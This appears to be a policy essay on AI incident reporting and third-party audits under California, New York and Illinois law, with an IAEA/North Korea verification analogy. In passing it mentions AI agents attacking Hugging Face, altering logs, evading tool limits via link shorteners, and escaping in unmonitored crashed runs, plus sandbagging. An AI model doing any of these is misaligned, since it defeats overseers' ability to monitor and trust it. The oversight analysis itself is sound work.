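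The first two recommendations would produce the most new reports but do little for accuracy. If California lowered its threshold and changed nothing else, its officials would receive many more one-paragraph descriptions that they had no power to check. The third and fifth recommendations would do more for accuracy, because investigators can test whether a report is true, but only if the transcripts still exist. Requiring developers to copy their logs to a separate system as they are written would also protect the evidence from agents that try to alter it.

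The fourth recommendation could help with incidents that a developer has missed or kept quiet about. If a website owner could identify the developer behind an agent, a regulator could ask that developer about an unreported incident.

### The case for trusting first

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, took a more patient view in November. Their paper, *Trust but Verify*, defends the general approach of SB 53. Its title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed a stricter bill.

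They argue that because AI changes so fast, a government that writes detailed rules now may be stuck with bad ones, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Because companies have most of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims.

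This approach is a reasonable start, and the events of the summer partly support it. Few legislators in 2025 would have written a rule about agents that leave notes for one another in a package server. But the approach depends on verification, and SB 53 relies much more on trust. A regulator that receives a short summary and cannot demand the records behind it can verify very little. The EU's version comes closer to combining trust with verification. Singer and colleagues acknowledge some of the weakness, writing that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

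Since working on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses all three moves. They show that companies and their regulators hire from the same small pool of experts, but they are no reason to reject the report's argument.

### Burden, secrecy and staff

Opponents of stronger reporting laws usually object first to the burden of compliance. When Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, she complained that it would "impose broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, and the rewrite aligned it with California's law. Requiring developers to report near misses would add to the burden. In October, Anthropic disclosed cases of agents using link-shortening services to get around a limit on a tool, and a broad definition of a near miss could oblige the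 company to report every such case.

Regulators would bear the burden too, and could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. A sensible law would require a simple periodic count of minor events and a prompt, detailed report of major ones. The objection is now somewhat weaker for the largest companies. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, whose leaders opposed California's earlier and stricter bill, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

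Confidentiality is a harder problem. The California Legislature justified exempting incident reports from public records law by finding that they could contain information that threatened public safety or compromised the response to an incident. That is true of a report describing an unpatched weakness. Companies may also write more candidly when competitors and plaintiffs cannot read the result. But secrecy prevents the kind of check that worked best in the summer, when victims and researchers compared a developer's account with their own records. Hugging Face cannot point out errors in an OpenAI filing that it cannot see. The regulator could ask the victim for its logs and make the comparison itself, without publishing anything.

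Regulators have few people who can do that work. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. In the investigation at OpenAI, three specialists spent six days on site and did not read all the evidence. The AI Office could carry out a few such investigations a year, but it could not examine every report in the same depth.

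The Commission can call on its scientific panel, whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and also has support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its new office, so the office won't have to compete with other public services for money, though AI companies will be trying to hire the same people.

### The White House demand

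In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate incident reports, but it named no penalty and had no comprehensive federal AI law to enforce. "Immediately" also doesn't specify when the time for reporting starts. Most of the delay in reporting the false police tip came before Anthropic had found it, and demanding faster reports doesn't shorten that part of the delay.

Three agencies published fuller federal guidance on control incidents the same month. Its definition of such an incident would include the Hugging Face attack, but the guidance is voluntary.

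State law can make guidance of this kind binding. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead of the state's, but it breaks state law if it fails to meet that standard. New York also requires a copy of each report. A company might accept a broader definition of an incident so that it has only one set of rules to follow. However, neither state has to designate a federal standard, and the guidance would first have to meet the conditions in their laws.

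The White House may itself close off that route. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT considers the laws in California and New York prime targets. If a challenge succeeded before Congress passed a replacement, developers would no longer face the state deadlines and fines that could back up the Force's demand for immediate disclosure.

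## Mandatory audits in Illinois and how much an audit can establish

Illinois will collect much the same reports from developers as California and New York, but it also requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor who can look at the records behind those reports. California and New York have no clear right to see such records. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate had passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification the law's significant new requirement.

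### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The rule covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets those conditions, whichever is later. The duty under Illinois law to publish and follow a safety framework also begins in 2028, so the first audits will cover a very new obligation. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the public may have to wait until late 2028 or beyond to read one.

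Lawmakers originally planned to start the audits in 2027. The X Radio reports that they changed the date and clarified the auditor's qualifications and the protection of company secrets after Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others raised concerns.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether free use of a company's models, which METR accepts for its research, would disqualify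 an auditor.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and it may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then writes a report that contains:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the relevant section of the Act
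- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

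Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Those officials may ask for access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. The Act also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought they might receive one. The Act therefore gives a private auditor better access to a developer's records than it gives the state's attorney general.

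Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can incur them by failing to have an audit, breaking its own safety framework or making a false statement that the Act forbids. A critical audit report might give the attorney general evidence of a violation, but it is not itself a violation. The Act does not penalize auditors for careless work.

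### Compliance and truth

The Act limits the audit to section 10, which deals with safety frameworks, the transparency reports that accompany new models, summaries of risk from internal use, and false statements. Incident reports come under section 15, so an auditor has no duty to check whether the developer filed them or whether they were accurate. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations generally.

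A safety framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor who checks whether staff followed that procedure might indirectly come across an incident that nobody reported. Like California and New York, Illinois lets developers follow a designated federal standard instead, but that standard must require audits of both incident reporting and risk assessments. It's odd that Illinois requires this of a federal standard when its own law doesn't clearly require it.

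The Act doesn't define "substantially complied" either. Suppose a developer's framework promises 20 tests for dangerous abilities before each release, and the developer runs 19. One auditor might find substantial compliance and list the missing test as a deviation. Another might decide that the developer did not substantially comply, especially if the missing test was the one for biological weapons. The Act also doesn't specify how sure the auditor has to be. In other industries, auditors state whether they offer "limited" assurance or the stronger "reasonable" assurance. Illinois doesn't require auditors to state either.

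Illinois's ban on false statements, which has the same terms as California's, makes accuracy part of the audit. An auditor could test compliance thoroughly by examining the test records behind the developer's statements and repeating some of the work. Or the auditor could confirm only that the company has a procedure for reviewing statements before publication and that staff followed it.

The two approaches would give different results for the invented developer that reported no incidents in 10,000 runs because its monitor skipped the crashed ones. Its staff followed the procedure and believed the report, so an auditor who checked only the procedure would pass the developer, while one who read the records of crashed runs would find the 14 escape attempts. The Act allows the thorough approach but does not require it. The company pays for the audit and the auditor wants to be hired again, so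 the cheaper approach will tempt both.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers could tell a light audit from a deep one. Each level adds to the auditor's access at the level before it. In the table, red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
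|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with its chain of thought visible and safety filters switched off if needed; written statements by the company | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; reading documents; interviews about who is responsible for what | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; confirming which model customers use; comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
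| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automatic monitoring; research into how the models work inside; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027, with investment soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, across all infrastructure; full access for several independently selected audit teams | Unannounced inspections; testing hardware for tampering; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring system itself | Possibly late 2027, with investment soon |

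Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company with revenue above $500 million, so cost is unlikely to keep a large developer at the lowest level.

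They count METR's first review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the earliest AAL-1 audits. METR's later study of the pace of Anthropic's research had some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and data on computing power, but it focused on one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The auditor can notice that a policy and a document contradict each other, or that a model readily writes working attack code after the company said it could not. But if the company describes a test that never happened, the auditor is unlikely to find out.

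At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. In whatever they examine, this should expose negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

An example shows why those assumptions matter. Suppose a developer ran 50 evaluations and the auditor repeats 10 of them, chosen at random. If carelessness spoiled 10 of the 50, the auditor has about a 92 percent chance of picking at least one bad evaluation. If the developer falsified just one, the chance is 20 percent. If the developer left the damaging evaluation off the list, the chance of picking it is zero. Random checks are therefore better at catching carelessness, which tends to affect many evaluations, than deliberate deception, which the developer can confine to one evaluation or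 keep off the list.

AAL-3 auditors are much more likely to catch concealment, because they can examine anything and watch the company's work as it happens. They should catch most of it, including undisclosed major training runs. Brundage and colleagues still would not expect a very sceptical reader to rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, because a determined company might tamper with the monitoring. They designed AAL-4 to withstand such tampering, and compare it to the verification of arms control treaties. They think it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with agreed safety standards.

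### Checks that test a report directly

Several AAL-2 methods test both what a developer has reported and how good its procedures are. The most obvious is to repeat some of the developer's evaluations. The auditor should choose which ones after receiving the full list, and use the same model version, prompts and scoring as the developer.

The auditor's results will rarely match the developer's exactly. If a developer reports that its model solved 20 percent of 200 tasks and the auditor gets 25 percent, chance could easily explain the difference. A result of 35 percent would be very hard to explain by chance, and the auditor should ask what changed between the two runs.

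Repeating an evaluation exactly also repeats its weaknesses, such as poor elicitation, so the auditor needs to run some evaluations differently, with better prompts, more attempts and tests that the company has never seen. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at or train on those private tests. They also want auditors to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

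Next, the auditor has to establish that the audited model is the one customers use. A developer might update the model after the audit begins, or give the auditor a version with stricter filters. The auditor can send the same prompts to both versions many times and compare the statistical patterns of the answers. Brundage and colleagues call this technique promising but caution that its limits need more study. There is little research on whether it can detect changes outside the model, such as changes to its standing instructions or the filters on its answers.

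This comparison doesn't help with a model that has no customers, like the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An audit of a company's main product could be thorough and correct and still miss the company's most dangerous system. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". To avoid it, an auditor needs a list of all the company's models and a way to check that none are missing.

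Records of computing power can provide that check, because training a large model takes an enormous amount of it. The auditor works out how much computing the company's hardware could have done, subtracts the training runs, experiments and customer use that the company has declared, and asks the company about the remainder, some of which will be idle time and failed jobs.

The totals have to be very precise to be useful. Suppose a company's data centres can perform 10^28 operations in a year and the auditor can account for 97 percent of them. The missing 3 percent is 3 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model well above the legal threshold of 10^26. An omitted batch of 2,000 test runs would be far too small to show up in these totals, so an auditor would need the logs of individual jobs to find it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for computing power is technically difficult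 and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

Interviews can reveal what the records leave out. An auditor might ask the engineer who ran a test, the manager who approved the release and a member of the safety team to describe the same decision separately, before they compare answers, and then compare their accounts with the written record. If the record shows a unanimous decision but the engineer remembers an objection, the auditor should use the discrepancy to decide which messages and drafts to request. It doesn't prove that anyone lied, because honest people forget things and disagree. A company can undermine the interviews by choosing who speaks or by having a lawyer sit in.

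A company may also refuse an auditor's request. If it gives no good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor infer that the withheld information is unfavorable, as auditors do in other fields. Without that rule, a company could get a better audit result by withholding a bad record than by handing it over.

### What a reader may conclude from "no dangerous capability"

If a developer publishes the sentence "our evaluation found no dangerous capability" and an auditor finds nothing wrong with it, the level of the audit determines what a reader can believe.

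- **AAL-1:** The auditor's own standard tests found nothing alarming in this system over a few weeks. The reader still has to trust the company's account of its own evaluation.
- **AAL-2:** The evaluation probably took place as described, the auditor got similar results from the parts that were repeated, and customers appear to be using the same model. An unfavourable result could still exist outside the auditor's sample.
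- **AAL-3:** The company very probably had no unfavourable result that it kept back, and no undisclosed major model. The reader has to trust that nobody interfered with the monitoring.
- **AAL-4:** The reader could accept the sentence even from a company that was determined to lie and had the means to do it well.

Even at AAL-4, the model might have an ability that nobody yet knows how to bring out. A high level of assurance can help a reader a great deal in deciding whether to trust a company. To judge whether the model could help build a weapon, the reader also has to consider how good the best available tests are.

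### The level Illinois could support

Illinois's terms could support an AAL-2 audit if the auditor were ambitious and the developer cooperated. "All materials reasonably necessary" could cover test logs, computing records, drafts and decision records. Because frameworks must address risks from internal use, the auditor would also have good reason to ask about unreleased models. An annual audit leaves time for months of work.

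The same wording could also lead to an audit weaker than AAL-1. The auditor has a right of access only to what it needs to judge compliance with section 10, and a developer could argue that the auditor needs only documents. The Act does not mention testing models, which even an AAL-1 auditor would do. A team that cannot take notes or copy files would also struggle to repeat an evaluation properly.

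Another gap is that the Act gives the auditor access to materials but doesn't mention access to staff. An auditor could hardly judge whether senior people have real authority without interviewing anyone. The Act's whistleblower section protects certain employees who give information to the state, federal authorities or particular colleagues, but it doesn't list the auditor. An engineer who wanted to tell the auditor about a hidden test result might therefore be safer calling the attorney general's hotline.

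Audits under this law cannot reach AAL-3, which requires authority to examine any system, continuous access over several years, and payment from someone other than the audited company. The law also omits some of the protections that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2, such as a waiting period for people who move between a developer and its auditor.

The report must describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, so an informed reader should be able to tell roughly which level the audit reached, unless the developer redacts those details. Illinois could make this easier by requiring the auditor to state the level.

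### California's auditor laws and the White House accord

California has begun setting rules for AI auditors but does not yet require frontier developers to hire them. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026), and signed AB 1405 the same day. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the state will require these organisations to have suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards.

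AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version included a conflict-of-interest rule about employment in the 12 months before an audit, according to LegiList.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further by creating a commission to write two sets of standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. One set would have covered legal requirements, and the other, more demanding set would have covered the best emerging practice. The distinction would have been useful because a certificate of legal compliance establishes little when the legal requirements are weak. Even without it, a California register of auditors could help Illinois, whose law requires auditors to be competent but creates no body to decide who qualifies.

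The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a signatory could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law, unless a state such as Illinois required one.

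### Too few auditors, box-ticking and who pays

A practical objection to compulsory audits is that very few people are qualified to do them. An auditor of a frontier developer needs staff who understand AI evaluation, computer security, company governance and sometimes biological weapons. Many of these experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Others may fear being sued by a company whose share price falls after a critical report, and Brundage and colleagues expect this to deter auditors from the riskiest systems, where their work would be most valuable. Illinois makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a suitable auditor, which could lead companies to hire unsuitable ones.

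The shortage of auditors is partly due to a lack of demand. Few people will train for a profession with no clients, and the legal duty to be audited, which begins in 2028, gives firms a reason to start hiring now. Only a few developers will meet Illinois's thresholds. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms team up with specialist AI organisations, under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. They also suggest that academics with the right technical skills train as auditors. They would let experts with a conflict of interest do limited technical work if they disclosed it, but would require lead auditors to hold no shares in the company. That seems a reasonable compromise for the first few years.

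Critics also worry that audits will become box-ticking. A developer writes its own safety framework, so it can make compliance easier by promising less. Illinois reduces this problem by listing ten subjects that every framework must address, though a developer could address each one vaguely. Standards also take years to write, while AI can change within months, so a checklist from 2027 might omit the main danger of 2028.

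Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit but leave auditors free to choose their methods and widen their inquiries when they find something unexpected. They also want an oversight body to inspect the auditors' work and withdraw their credentials if it is poor, like the board that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Such a body could test an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Illinois has no such body. Its requirement that a named person sign the report is still worth having, since research on financial auditing has found that signatures improve results.

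The hardest objection to answer is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues regard the ban as necessary but insufficient, and cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

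Rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides about 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. Such a limit would be difficult to apply to frontier AI developers. If six developers were covered and one firm audited them all for equal fees, each would provide about 17 percent of the firm's income from those audits. To keep each developer to 10 percent, the firm would have to earn at least 40 percent of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI might need a higher limit, and want auditors to publish their financial ties.

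A better remedy would be for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement researchers have tested in a field experiment with pollution auditors. Illinois is already set to charge large developers a share of the cost of running the Act, so it could collect the auditors' fees in the same way and assign an auditor to each company. The developers would still bear the cost, but auditors would no longer risk losing a client by reporting bad news.

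## North Korea's 1992 nuclear declaration and the use of small discrepancies

Anyone who compares a developer's report with its records will find numbers that don't match. Most mismatches will have ordinary explanations, so the checker has to decide which ones to pursue and how far. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons, faced that decision in 1992. North Korea had declared about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb. Nine months later, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of undeclared sites because of inconsistencies in that declaration, its first such demand.

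### About 100 grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it submitted an initial report on its nuclear material. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors then had to verify that the report was correct and assess whether it was complete.

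The plutonium came from a plant at Yongbyon that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Plutonium forms in a nuclear reactor's fuel, and plants like this one separate it chemically, a process called reprocessing. North Korea said it had done this at the plant only once, in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor nearby.

Accounts differ on how much plutonium the rods held and how much of it North Korea recovered. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that they held about 130 grams, of which North Korea recovered about 90. *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, by the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis, reports that they held 90 grams, of which 62 were recovered. In both accounts, about 30 percent stayed in the waste and equipment, where inspectors could look for it.

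### Three mismatches

North Korea readily let the inspectors take samples of the plutonium, the waste and the dust inside the glove boxes, sealed cabinets where technicians handle plutonium. "They didn't know what we could learn," one inspector recalled in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews by an American government laboratory. The IAEA had greatly improved its methods after missing Iraq's secret weapons programme. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, thought that traditional inspections might have missed the discrepancies (Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*).

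The first mismatch was in the dates of reprocessing. Plutonium-241, one form of plutonium, slowly decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago it took place. The ratio of americium-241 to remaining plutonium-241 is about 5 percent after one year, about 10 percent after two, and about 16 percent after three. Albright reports that dust from the glove boxes indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, although North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

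The second mismatch was between the plutonium and the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium is plutonium-240. If the declared plutonium and the waste came from the same rods, they should have contained the same proportion, but they did not. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared them to two gloves that don't match. There had to be other waste that matched the declared plutonium, and other plutonium that matched the declared waste.

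Finally, the IAEA calculated that the fuel had received more radiation in the reactor than North Korea claimed, which implied that it contained more plutonium.

None of these measurements showed how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. Inspectors considered two explanations, both compatible with the same small discrepancy. North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from an old research reactor, yielding at most a few tens of grams. Or it might have secretly removed fuel from the newer reactor and separated several kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb.

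### From questions to a special inspection

The IAEA first asked for explanations, operating records and more samples. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some officials thought these answers could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove box measurements. North Korea supplied few records to support its answers.

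The IAEA also asked to visit two places it suspected of holding nuclear waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the Security Council that separating a kilogram of plutonium produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, while a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist. Separating the declared 100 grams would therefore have left about 20 cubic metres of waste, and separating eight kilograms would have left about 1,600. Finding the waste could help show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

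In September 1992, North Korea let inspectors into a building near the laboratory. According to Albright, their hosts first took them to a coal plant, then made them wait over a weekend and leave their equipment at a checkpoint. The inspectors saw a one-storey building containing military equipment, and afterwards disagreed about whether it could be a waste site.

American satellite photographs later gave them better reason for suspicion. Older pictures showed that the building had a second storey, which someone had since hidden by piling earth around it. At another site, someone had buried what looked like a waste store and planted trees on top. Blix dated this work to autumn 1992, when the IAEA was already asking questions. But an American official told Albright that the camouflage was added shortly before inspections began.

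Blix raised both sites with North Korea's atomic energy minister in Vienna at the end of November. He asked for an informal visit because he thought North Korea would find it easier to accept than a special inspection. In January 1993 he sent senior officials to Pyongyang, and another inspection team then spent nearly two weeks discussing the inconsistencies. North Korea said the sites were military and refused access.

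On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection under Article 73 of the agreement. That article applies when a country's information and explanations are "not adequate" for the IAEA to do its job, so he did not have to prove that North Korea had lied. The IAEA's Board of Governors backed him on 25 February, after studying the satellite pictures in a closed session. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

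On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was violating its agreement by refusing access, and reported this to the Security Council. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no plutonium had gone to weapons. It did not find that North Korea had made a bomb or hidden a particular amount of plutonium.

### The evidence that disappeared

North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, but the IAEA never got the access it wanted. The IAEA had another chance in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from the small reactor. North Korea claimed that virtually all of this fuel had been there since 1986. Inspectors wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions in the reactor and measure how much radiation each had received. The measurements could have shown whether North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel in 1989, when American intelligence had seen the reactor shut down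 for about 70 days.

North Korea removed almost all the fuel in less than a month and offered inspectors rods from the storage pond. The IAEA refused the offer because nobody could tell where in the reactor those rods had been. Fischer writes that the hasty unloading made it virtually impossible to reconstruct the fuel's history (*The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, 1997).

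The United States then negotiated a freeze on North Korea's nuclear programme and postponed the question of what had happened before 1992. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 1998 that North Korea would not let inspectors monitor its liquid waste tanks, so it could have altered that evidence too. The IAEA still could not verify the declaration about a decade after it was made.

The worst-case American estimate was that North Korea had concealed 8 to 9 kilograms of plutonium produced in the small reactor, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid 2005*. About 15 years after the dispute began, North Korea handed over thousands of pages of records, and Lewis reports that an initial review found no evidence of such a large operation. Albright, who had done much to publicise the discrepancies, said the records were consistent with North Korea's account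 and would be extremely difficult to forge.

The IAEA was right to pursue the discrepancies, because North Korea never adequately explained them. Through its questions, the agency learned a good deal about where the declaration was weak, but not how much plutonium it left out. American officials spoke of one or two bombs with more confidence than the inspectors' evidence supported.

### The material balance

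North Korea's case depended on the composition of its plutonium. At an ordinary plant, inspectors more often start by checking the quantity. They take the opening stock, add what the plant received, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with the closing stock. If the operator were honest and the instruments were perfect, the two figures would be equal.

Large nuclear programmes always have differences between their recorded and measured stocks, because instruments are never perfect. According to figures presented at ISODARCO, a school on disarmament and conflict, American records implied a stock of 102.3 tonnes of plutonium, but measurements found 99.5 tonnes. The 2.8-tonne difference would be enough for roughly 500 bombs. In Britain, measurements found 0.29 tonnes more plutonium than the records implied. The company that ran Britain's Sellafield plant compared such differences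 to those in gold refining, where the yield never exactly matches the estimate.

In an invented example, a plant starts the month with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 310 and ships 290. It should have 60 left, but staff measure 58:

40 + 310 − 290 − 58 = 2 kilograms unaccounted for.

Suppose the combined error of these measurements has a standard deviation of 1.5 kilograms. If nothing were missing, measurement error alone would produce a shortfall of at least 2 kilograms in about 9 percent of months. An inspector who investigated only shortfalls above 3 kilograms, or two standard deviations, would let this one pass. Even with that threshold, a plant with nothing missing would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm in a year of monthly checks.

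But a thief who took 2 kilograms every month would stay below the threshold about three-quarters of the time, and an inspector who judged each month separately might dismiss the other months as false alarms. After a year the thief would have 24 kilograms, enough for about four bombs. Inspectors therefore also add up the monthly differences. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of months. After four months of theft, the total shortfall would average 8 kilograms, with a standard deviation of 3. Without theft, a shortfall that large would occur only about 0.4 percent of the time. After 12 months, the average would be 24 kilograms and the standard deviation 5.2, and the chance of a shortfall that large without theft would be about two in a million.

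A 2-kilogram shortfall every month rules out bad luck but not an honest mistake. A scale that read 0.65 percent too high when plutonium arrived would create the same shortfall. Inspectors would have to test the scale before accusing anyone.

Poor records can also make the calculation unreliable. In 1992, the IAEA checked South Africa's uranium by calculating balances and auditing the operating records. The Belfer Center notes that it found "apparent discrepancies". An inspector told PNNL that one difficulty was that almost all the material was in leftover uranium, which the plant's operators had considered worthless. South Africa had also built and dismantled nuclear weapons, which it disclosed only in 1993. A discrepancy can therefore have a mundane cause even when a country is hiding something important.

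A material balance cannot by itself reveal a stock left out of every entry. North Korea could have declared 100 grams of plutonium, shown inspectors 100 grams and balanced its books while hiding more. The IAEA found the problem by comparing the declared plutonium with traces that North Korea had not thought to make consistent with its declaration.

### Why a small mismatch is evidence

The general argument for following up small discrepancies starts from the premise that honest reports contain errors, so a mismatch cannot prove concealment. Blix told the Security Council that such errors occur and that inspectors normally clear them up by looking more closely.

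The next premise is that someone hiding something has to keep many records consistent with a false account. North Korea's declaration had to fit the plutonium, the waste, the dust in the glove boxes, the reactor's history and the dates of the work. Five records make ten pairs, any of which could contain a contradiction. The person hiding something may also not know what can be learned from some of the records, as North Korea didn't know what could be learned from the dust.

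If both premises are true, false reports should contain unexplained mismatches more often than honest ones, so a mismatch is some evidence of concealment. The explanation given when someone asks about it is often better evidence. If the mismatch came from an honest mistake, there is a true explanation, and somebody can usually find the record that supports it. A concealer has to invent an explanation that fits everything the inspector already knows or might discover later.

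The second premise is weaker. A developer that controls all its own records may be able to keep them consistent, or leave out a whole project without creating any contradictions in the rest. A carefully falsified report might even contain fewer discrepancies than an honest one written in a hurry.

Several mismatches can also have one cause. If North Korea's explanation of its uneven reactor was true, it could account for more than one of the inconsistencies. An inspector who treated each as independent evidence would become far too confident. And if false records are hard to keep consistent, the consistent records North Korea supplied later count somewhat in its favor.

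### The argument in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much difference the follow-up can make. Suppose a regulator receives 2,000 reports, and 5 percent of them conceal something material. Checkers find a discrepancy in 60 percent of these false reports and 20 percent of the honest ones. When they ask about the discrepancy, 70 percent of the false reporters and 5 percent of the honest ones fail to explain it.

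| | False reports | Honest reports | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Reports with a discrepancy | 60 | 380 | About 14% |
| Discrepancy still unexplained after a question | 42 | 19 | About 69% |

The discrepancy alone raises the probability of concealment from 5 to about 14 percent, which is enough to justify a question but far from enough for an accusation. The failed explanation then raises it to about 69 percent. The follow-up provides most of the evidence because a false report is three times as likely as an honest one to contain a discrepancy, but that discrepancy is 14 times as likely to remain unexplained after questioning.

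A satisfactory answer is also informative, because it returns the checker's estimate almost exactly to its starting value. Among the reports whose discrepancies had good explanations, 18 of 379, or just under 5 percent, would be false.

The method still misses more than half of the false reports. Forty contain no discrepancy, and another 18 come with a convincing explanation. The result also depends heavily on how often honest reporters can explain their discrepancies. If 20 percent of them could not because of poor records, there would be 76 unexplained honest reports instead of 19, and the probability of concealment would be only about 36 percent.

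A refusal to answer can have an innocent explanation. North Korea might have refused to open a military building even if it contained no waste, especially during the large military exercise that the United States and South Korea held in March 1993. The IAEA offered to discuss arrangements that would protect legitimate military secrets. Refusing access after such an offer is stronger evidence of concealment, because the offer weakens the most obvious innocent reason for refusing.

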